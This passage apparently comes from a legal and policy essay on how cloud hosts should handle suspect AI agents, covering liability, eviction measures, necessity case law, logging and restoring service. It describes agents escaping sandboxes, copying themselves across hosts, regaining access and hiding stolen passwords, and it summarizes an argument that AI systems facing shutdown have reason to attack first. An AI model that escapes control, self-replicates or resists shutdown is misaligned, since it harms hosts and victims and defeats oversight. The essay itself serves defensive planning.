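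An overload is harder to describe in these terms. A host that shuts down an agent for using too much memory is objecting to what the agent does, not to what the memory contains. A suspension also stops the customer from computing anything, which goes well beyond restricting access to particular material. The host could reply that a program is material and that "otherwise objectionable" is broad, but the Ninth Circuit has since warned against reading that phrase without limits. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), it refused to let a security company use the phrase to defend blocking a competitor's products for anticompetitive reasons.

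A host that promised not to act without warning faces a further difficulty. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit allowed contract claims to proceed because Meta's duty came from its own promise. That case concerned a different part of Section 230, but a customer could make a similar argument here. A host would be safer relying on a good suspension clause than on this immunity.

### Who can sue

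The customer has the clearest claim because it has a contract with the host. Its own clients often suffer too, but their position is much weaker. Millions of people used Railway, but they had no contract with Google. They could seek compensation from Railway, which presumably limits its liability too, and Railway could seek it from Google up to Google's cap. Large losses among Railway's users may therefore lead to only small payments from Railway and Google. One Railway customer told InfoQ that it had made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud, and it probably paid for most of that itself.

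A client could try to sue the host for negligence instead, but English and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to people outside the contract. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), workmen carelessly cut the electricity supply to a factory. The English Court of Appeal let the factory recover the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit it would have made on later batches while the power was off. A business that loses a day's sales because its supplier's host made a mistake has suffered the same kind of loss as the factory did on those later batches. However, people whose personal data a host destroys in breach of EU data protection law can claim compensation directly.

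Even without a contract with the host, an intruding agent's operator could sue if the host destroyed the operator's property. But the operator would have to admit that its agent was there, and the customer whose container the agent entered might then sue the operator. Few operators would want to sue on those terms, though one that had lost months of valuable research might consider it.

The agent cannot sue because it has no legal personality. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing this for future AI systems that are highly capable and pursue their own goals. Under their proposal, these systems could make contracts, own property and sue for civil wrongs, as companies already can.

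Salib and Goldstein's reasons concern human safety more than fairness to AI. If people may switch off or alter an AI system whenever they dislike its goals, a system that wants to keep pursuing those goals has a reason to attack first. People who understand this have a reason to shut it down sooner, which gives the system even more reason to attack. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. Contracts could change this, because each side has more to lose from a fight if it expects to profit from many future trades, and courts that enforce the trades make them easier to rely on. Salib and Goldstein doubt that merely forbidding people to harm AI systems would work as well, because people would gain little from keeping such a promise.

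Applied to hosting, the proposal would let an agent rent its own container and own its saved state. The agent could sue a host that deleted it without a good reason, if a copy survived or somebody else could bring the claim. Critics could object that an agent with money and lawyers would be harder to stop in an emergency and might use the courts to delay a justified shutdown. That objection is weaker if the agent can only claim damages afterwards than if it has a right to keep running. An agent that rented its container on standard terms would also have accepted the suspension clause and the 12-month cap, so it would probably recover no more than a human customer does now.

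## Choosing between waiting, throttling, suspending and deleting

Damages rarely cover the losses from a mistaken eviction, so a customer is best protected when the host picks the right measure in the first place. Supporters of all four views would want a proportionate measure, but they would judge proportionality differently. A lawyer relying on the contract would ask whether the host reasonably concluded that it had to act, and one relying on property law would ask whether something milder would have worked. People who want notice first would count the harm that surprise does to the customer, while those who favour a duty to act would consider the victim first. The four groups also disagree about whether the host should warn anyone before it acts.

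The host can narrow these disagreements by estimating how likely it is that the agent is doing harm, how fast the harm is growing, who bears it, what the measure would break, and whether the host could undo the measure.

### Estimating the harm and the cost of stopping it

An alarm from monitoring software is often weak evidence. In the earlier example of a host with a million containers, only about 9 percent of the flagged containers were attacking anyone. A complaint from the target of an attack is stronger evidence, especially if the target's logs match the host's. The customer can sometimes settle the matter in one sentence, so there is a practical reason to ask first when there is time.

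How much harm a host risks by asking before it acts depends on how fast the harm happens. Suppose an agent will do $20,000 of damage over four hours, with the damage doubling every hour. It does about $1,300 in the first hour and $10,700 in the last, so the host can spend the first hour checking and still prevent most of the damage. But an agent copying a file of passwords may finish within a minute, and suspending it an hour later won't undo the copying.

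The choice also depends on who would be harmed. Unlike the customer, who accepted a suspension clause, a stranger whose database the agent is copying has agreed to nothing, which is a good reason to give the stranger's losses full weight. But the customer's own clients didn't accept the clause either, and they may include patients or people waiting for their wages. The harm a measure causes therefore depends on the agent's task and on whatever else runs in the same container.

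*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exactly undoing an agent's action. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever acted must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. The same requirements suit a host's actions against an agent. Throttling an overnight job can meet all three, apart from the lost time. Suspending an online shop fails them as soon as a shopper buys elsewhere, and deleting the shop without a backup fails them immediately.

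### An invented example: four hours' notice

In this example, which uses invented figures, a host normally gives customers four hours' notice before suspending an agent, and its software has just flagged one. If the agent is harmful, it will do $20,000 of damage during those four hours. Suspending it now would prevent the damage, but would cost the customer $9,000 if the agent is harmless. Throttling it would reduce the damage to $2,000, but would cost the customer $2,700 if the agent is harmless.

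Let *p* be the probability that the agent is harmful.

| Measure during the four hours | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $20,000 | $0 | 20,000*p* |
| Throttle | $2,000 | $2,700 | 2,000*p* + 2,700(1 − *p*) |
| Suspend | $0 | $9,000 | 9,000(1 − *p*) |

Waiting and throttling cost the same when 20,000*p* = 2,000*p* + 2,700(1 − *p*), or 20,700*p* = 2,700, so *p* is about 0.13. Throttling and suspending cost the same when 2,000*p* + 2,700(1 − *p*) = 9,000(1 − *p*), or 8,300*p* = 6,300, so *p* is about 0.76. Waiting is therefore cheapest when *p* is below 0.13, throttling when it is between 0.13 and 0.76, and suspending when it is above 0.76.

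If the host knows only that its software raised an alarm, and 9 percent of such alarms are correct, it should wait, because waiting costs $1,800 on average and suspending costs $8,190. Suppose the host then runs a second, independent check that catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless agents. If that check also flags the agent, the probability that the agent is an attacker rises to about 64 percent, and the host should throttle it.

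The host doesn't need a precise estimate of the probability that the agent is misbehaving. Throttling has the lowest expected loss at both 0.2 and 0.7, so two employees who disagree strongly about the evidence can still agree to throttle.

A host that cannot throttle has to choose between waiting and suspending, and on these figures it should suspend when the probability is above about 0.31. It would then suspend many customers whom a host able to throttle would only slow down. At a probability of 0.5, suspension costs $4,500 on average and throttling costs $2,350. A customer who lost $9,000 to a suspension could fairly ask why the host had no way to throttle.

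### What the sum leaves out

Suppose now that the $20,000 loss falls only on the host and its customers, and that the agent would also do $80,000 of damage to outsiders, which throttling would cut to $8,000. Waiting is then cheapest only below about 0.03, and suspension is cheapest above about 0.39. A host that never expects to compensate outsiders has a financial reason to ignore the $80,000, and it will wait too long if it ignores that damage.

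The example also assumes that throttling works. Against a slow intrusion like the one in July, it might reduce the damage only from $20,000 to $19,000. Throttling is then never the cheapest measure, and the host again chooses between waiting and suspending, with the threshold at about 0.31. Isolation might be a better middle course if the agent can do its legitimate work without the connections that the host cuts.

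Averages are much less helpful for rare disasters, because the host has no good way to tell how rare they are. Suppose one harmful agent in 10,000 would disable a hospital network and do $500 million of damage. That adds $50,000 to the average cost of leaving a harmful agent alone. If throttling would not prevent the disaster, the host should then suspend an agent when the probability that it is harmful is above about 0.11, instead of 0.31. If the true figure is one in a million, the disaster adds only $500 to the average and barely changes the threshold.

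If hosts avoided this guesswork by always acting to prevent the worst outcome, as some people would, they would have to suspend nearly every agent, because almost any agent with an internet connection could conceivably contribute to a disaster. They might even cause a disaster by suspending an agent that a hospital relied on. A more workable rule is to suspend at a low probability of harm only if something specific points to a catastrophe, such as an agent trying to log in to the hospital's control systems.

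The calculation also assumes that the host decides once and then does nothing more for four hours. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which concerns limits built into computer chips, notes that slowing an AI system gives people time to investigate. A host can throttle an agent for twenty minutes while someone reads the logs. If losses build up evenly, this costs a harmless customer about $225 instead of $2,700, so a short throttle may be worthwhile even when the table shows waiting as slightly cheaper.

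Finding the cheapest measure doesn't determine who should pay for it. A host that suspends agents whenever *p* is 0.8 follows the table correctly but is wrong one time in five, and each mistake costs an innocent customer $9,000. Three old American cases, two about boats and one about a sick guest, are relevant to who should pay and to whether the host may evict at all.

### Eviction into danger

On 13 November 1904, Sylvester Ploof was sailing a loaded sloop on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a storm struck. By his account, he tied up at Henry Putnam's private dock to save them, and Putnam's servant cast the boat off. The storm wrecked it on the shore and injured the family. In *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (1908), the Supreme Court of Vermont held that Ploof had a valid claim if he could prove this. Necessity entitled him to use the dock, so Putnam could not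 rely on his ordinary right to keep strangers off it.

In *Depue v. Flatau*, decided by the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1907, a cattle buyer named Orlando Depue fell ill one January night after supper as a guest at a farmhouse seven miles from his home. He said that he fainted and asked to stay, but his hosts denied that he did either. The farmer's son helped him into his sleigh, saw that he couldn't hold the reins, threw them over his shoulders and started the horses. A passing farmer found Depue by the road the next morning, nearly frozen, and Depue lost several fingers.

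The court sent the case to a jury. If the family knew how ill Depue was, they had wronged him by sending him out alone. But the judges added that the family had no absolute duty to keep him overnight. Their duty depended on what they could conveniently offer and whether they could have reached his friends or a neighbour.

An agent can't freeze or drown, and present law doesn't protect it from eviction for its own sake. These cases apply only when people or their property are in danger. A host that stops an agent that controls a patient's medical equipment could put the patient in Depue's position, even though the host has never met the patient. The cases offer less guidance when the agent itself is the danger, because Ploof's sloop wasn't harming anyone.

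In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, the Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) considered whether a ship's owner had to pay for damage to the dock where the ship stayed tied. The crew kept replacing the lines as they wore through, while the waves threw the ship against the dock. The judges thought the crew had shown good seamanship, but they upheld an award of $500 because the crew had deliberately saved the ship in a way that damaged the dock. They added that if Putnam had let Ploof stay and the sloop had damaged the dock, Ploof would have had to pay.

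Together, the cases suggest that when an agent is overloading a host's machines while doing something vital, the host should let the essential part of the work continue until someone can take over, and then charge the customer for the damage. Under a similar rule in section 904 of the German Civil Code, an owner can't forbid an interference that is necessary to avert a present and much greater danger, but can claim compensation for it. English judges have been less willing to accept necessity as a defence. In *Southwark v Williams* (1971), the Court of Appeal refused to let homeless families rely on it to stay in empty council houses.

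A harmless customer whom the host suspended reasonably but mistakenly may also be able to rely on *Vincent*. The host protected itself and others by harming that customer, much as the crew protected the ship by letting it damage the dock. The judges distinguished cases in which the claimant's own property was the threat, so a customer whose agent really was attacking someone could not make this argument.

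Two dissenting judges thought that a dock owner who contracts to let ships moor takes the risk of storm damage, and a host could argue that its customers likewise take the risk of mistaken suspension. Since hosting contracts often deal with this risk expressly, the host would usually win. There is still a good argument for offering some compensation voluntarily, because a host that paid for even part of the harm from its false alarms would have more reason to reduce them.

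The Vermont judges also described *Mouse's Case*, an old English case in which a storm threatened a ferry with 47 passengers and one of them threw another's casket overboard to save everybody. He did not have to pay for it, but if the ferryman had overloaded the boat, the casket's owner could claim against the ferryman. This should worry hosts that sell more capacity than they have. A host that throttles an honest customer because it has overfilled a machine seems to be in a similar position to a ferryman who overloaded his boat.

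### Stopping an agent midway

Suppose a host suspends an agent that has just told a bank to send $500 but hasn't yet recorded the bank's reply. When the agent restarts, it may not know that it has paid. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank by restoring an agent to a point before a payment it had already made. The agent paid again in all ten trials, and the bank's protection against duplicates didn't catch the second payment. In ten trials without a restoration, the agent never paid twice.

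The outcome depends partly on how the host stops the agent. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five widely used agent frameworks and found that no two handled interruptions the same way. LangGraph did not repeat finished tasks after an orderly pause, but it did repeat recorded work after Khan abruptly killed the process. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation.

A host should block new tasks, let any payment in progress finish, save the agent's state and then suspend it. This may take only a few seconds. If the host suspects that the payment itself is a theft, it should instead cut the connection at once and alert the customer.

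After a host stops an agent, someone may still have to deal with the effects of what it did. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes actions that a further step can roughly make up for, such as a mistaken notification that a second message can cancel, from those that nobody can reverse, such as a completed financial settlement. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, finds that very few can reverse their effects on outside systems. Perez proposes a legal waiting period before certain actions become final, so that a bank might hold an agent's transfer before settling it. A host could then stop the agent immediately, and the customer would still have time to cancel the payment.

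Equipment raises a harder problem, since it may keep running without the agent. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. Stopping the agent might not turn off the oven. Or suppose an agent controls the ventilation in a barn with 20,000 chickens, and the host suspends it on a hot afternoon for sending too many web requests. The birds could die before the farmer reads the host's email.

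Under *Depue*, much would depend on whether the host knew or should have known about the barn. A host normally doesn't know, but it could find out by asking customers to register agents that control equipment. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes something similar for companies that provide AI models. In one of its scenarios, a company limits how often customers can use a dangerous model but exempts safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, that it approved in advance. The company then contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss switching to other systems.

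If registration brought gentler treatment, many customers would describe their agents as critical. The host could respond by requiring a phone number that someone answers at night and a backup the customer has tested. These would also make stopping the agent safer, because the host could call the farmer, wait for the fans to switch to manual control and then suspend the agent. The host would not have to keep the agent running indefinitely, just as Depue's hosts did not have to keep him overnight.

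If the agent running the fans is also attacking a bank, the host should try to block the connections to the bank and keep the one to the barn. If it can't separate them, the threat to many people's savings would probably justify suspension even if the chickens died. But if a person depended on the equipment, the host would need to get help to that person before, or at least when, it cut the connection.

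### Why deletion is the hardest to justify

In the invented example, deletion would prevent the same $20,000 of damage as suspension. If a harmless customer would have to spend $60,000 rebuilding its deleted files, the average cost of deletion is $60,000(1 − *p*), compared with $9,000(1 − *p*) for suspension. Suspension is cheaper whenever *p* is below 1, and the two cost the same if the host is certain that the agent is harmful. So the host needs another reason to delete, however strong its evidence of an attack.

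Even when the agent is at fault, the loss of evidence is a reason not to delete it, because the victim, the customer and the host may all need the files later. Deletion can also destroy the customer's records, which often sit beside the agent's working files, and a host that hasn't read either can't easily tell them apart. If the host later discovers a mistake, it can apologise and pay whatever the contract allows, but it can't restore the customer to its earlier position. A backup may only partly help, since it won't include work done after it was made.

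A host sometimes has good reason to delete files. The customer may request it, the law may forbid the host to keep certain images, or malicious code may have reached the backup system, where it could damage other customers' backups. In these cases the host can usually delete only the files involved. It should preserve evidence first, unless doing so would be unlawful or dangerous.

### Agents that have copied themselves elsewhere

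Deleting one copy of an agent achieves little if nine other hosts are also running copies. Suppose that ten copies each do $2,000 of the $20,000 in damage, so suspending one prevents only $2,000. If suspension would still cost a harmless customer $9,000, waiting has the lower expected cost until *p*, the probability that the agent is harmful, reaches about 0.82. If the other copies take over the suspended copy's work, suspending it prevents no damage.

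But unexplained copies are also evidence. Many businesses deliberately run the same program in several places, so copies alone don't prove much, but if an agent has spread to machines its customer never rented, *p* may well be above 0.82 already.

The hosts would do better to act together, though there may be nobody with the power to make them. Perez cites Conficker, a self-copying program that spread from November 2008. Security companies, internet registries and service providers cooperated to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything". A host that finds copies elsewhere can at least suggest a time to act and share technical details that reveal no private content. A host whose own copy is doing serious damage shouldn't wait until the other nine are ready.

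The evidence may disappear in the meantime. *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* (Borah, 2026) describes the July agents as working through short-lived sandboxes and moving among them. If a host decides to preserve such a sandbox an hour after the alarm, the sandbox may already be gone, so the host needs to send the logs to another machine as the agent works.

It is also hard to tell when the last copy is gone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that after a rogue agent has spread, people will be tempted to switch disabled systems back on while a surviving copy stays quiet. Replacing the network and computers would give nearly complete confidence that no copy remains, but the paper says this is unlikely to happen unless the damage had been close to existential. An ordinary host can at least rebuild the affected containers from clean copies and replace every password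 the agent could have read. OpenAI's experience on 19 July, when later agents regained access with material that earlier ones had left behind, suggests this is worth doing.

### When the operator is unknown or never replies

A host may be unable to warn an intruding agent's operator. In July, OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. A law that required hosts to notify the operator before acting would most protect the intruders who best hid their identity.

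A better rule would require reasonable efforts. In English law, the Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977 sometimes lets someone holding uncollected goods sell them without giving notice if reasonable attempts to trace the owner have failed. The Act covers physical things, not data, but the same standard would suit a host. The host could notify the customer whose container the agent entered, contact the model provider if the traffic shows which model is involved, and report a serious attack to the police.

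The host shouldn't count a message to the agent as notice to its operator. The agent might pass it on, ignore it or treat it as an obstacle, and it has no legal authority to accept notice for anyone. If the agent sends a reply that it says is from the operator, that is weak evidence that the operator received the message.

A customer's silence is different, because the host knows who the customer is and has an agreed way to reach them, but it still isn't evidence of guilt. The customer may be asleep, or unable to reply because the suspension disabled their email account, as happened to SSLMate. The host should try a second channel, preferably one that doesn't depend on the suspended account.

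Silence can justify continuing a suspension, but it is a poor reason for deletion. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a 200-gigabyte saved state would cost $4 a month. A host with 10,000 abandoned agents would pay $40,000 a month, so it can't be expected to keep everything forever, and data protection law limits how long it may keep personal data. The host could set a deletion date some months ahead, announce it through every channel it has, and keep anything needed for a likely lawsuit or investigation.

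### What the host should record

*OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository*, by Singapore's communications regulator IMDA, advises organisations that run agents to log every command, web request and tool call. A host sees only some of this activity. The customer or model provider may have records of the rest, and the host should ask them early to preserve those records.

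*SoK* (2026), a survey of security weaknesses in AI agents, recommends storing logs on a separate machine and linking the entries mathematically so that any later change can be detected. It also recommends cutting an agent's outbound connections and cancelling its temporary passwords while preserving its current session. The host can then copy the agent's working memory, which would otherwise be lost when it suspends the agent.

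The host should record its own decisions as carefully as the agent's actions. For example, a log might read: "03:12, repeated login attempts against one bank. 03:20, bank confirms it ordered no test. 03:22, outbound connections blocked. Throttling rejected because the attempts are slow. 03:31, disk and memory copied. 03:34, customer phoned, no answer." The sentence about throttling may be the most useful, because a court is likely to ask why the host didn't use a milder measure. The host should also note who made the decision and how confident they were at the time, since it is easy to overstate that confidence later.

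### When to restore service

If the host finds that the agent was harmless, it should restore service at once. If the agent was harmful, the host should restore service once the customer has fixed the cause and the host has checked the fix. In either case, the host can return the customer's data and restart unrelated programs much sooner than it can restart the agent.

Perez proposes that emergency government orders state the conditions for restarting and expire after a short period unless officials renew them on fresh evidence. A host could treat its own suspensions the same way. If every suspension ended after 24 hours unless an employee reviewed it and recorded a reason to continue, a customer would be much less likely to stay offline just because nobody had looked at the case. The host would need enough staff to review suspensions properly, or it would start renewing them automatically.

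Before a paused agent runs again, the customer should compare its saved state with what it actually did, particularly its payments, messages and deletions. Only one party should restart it. When Khan had several processes resume the same paused agent at once, they often repeated the action that had been waiting for approval, even when they ran on separate machines. If the host and the customer both restart the agent, the customer could make the same payment twice.

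Restoring an old version of a file can also erase newer work. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edits after a colleague had changed the same file. Restoring the whole original file erased the colleague's work every time. Combining the versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. A host that has suspended a shared project for three days should therefore ask the customer which version to keep.

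The host can then let the agent run with limited connections and a low cap on requests, and lift the restrictions as it continues to behave normally. How long this should take depends on the original problem. An agent that got stuck in a loop may need an hour of monitoring. An agent that hid stolen passwords in several places should stay offline until the customer has replaced all the passwords.
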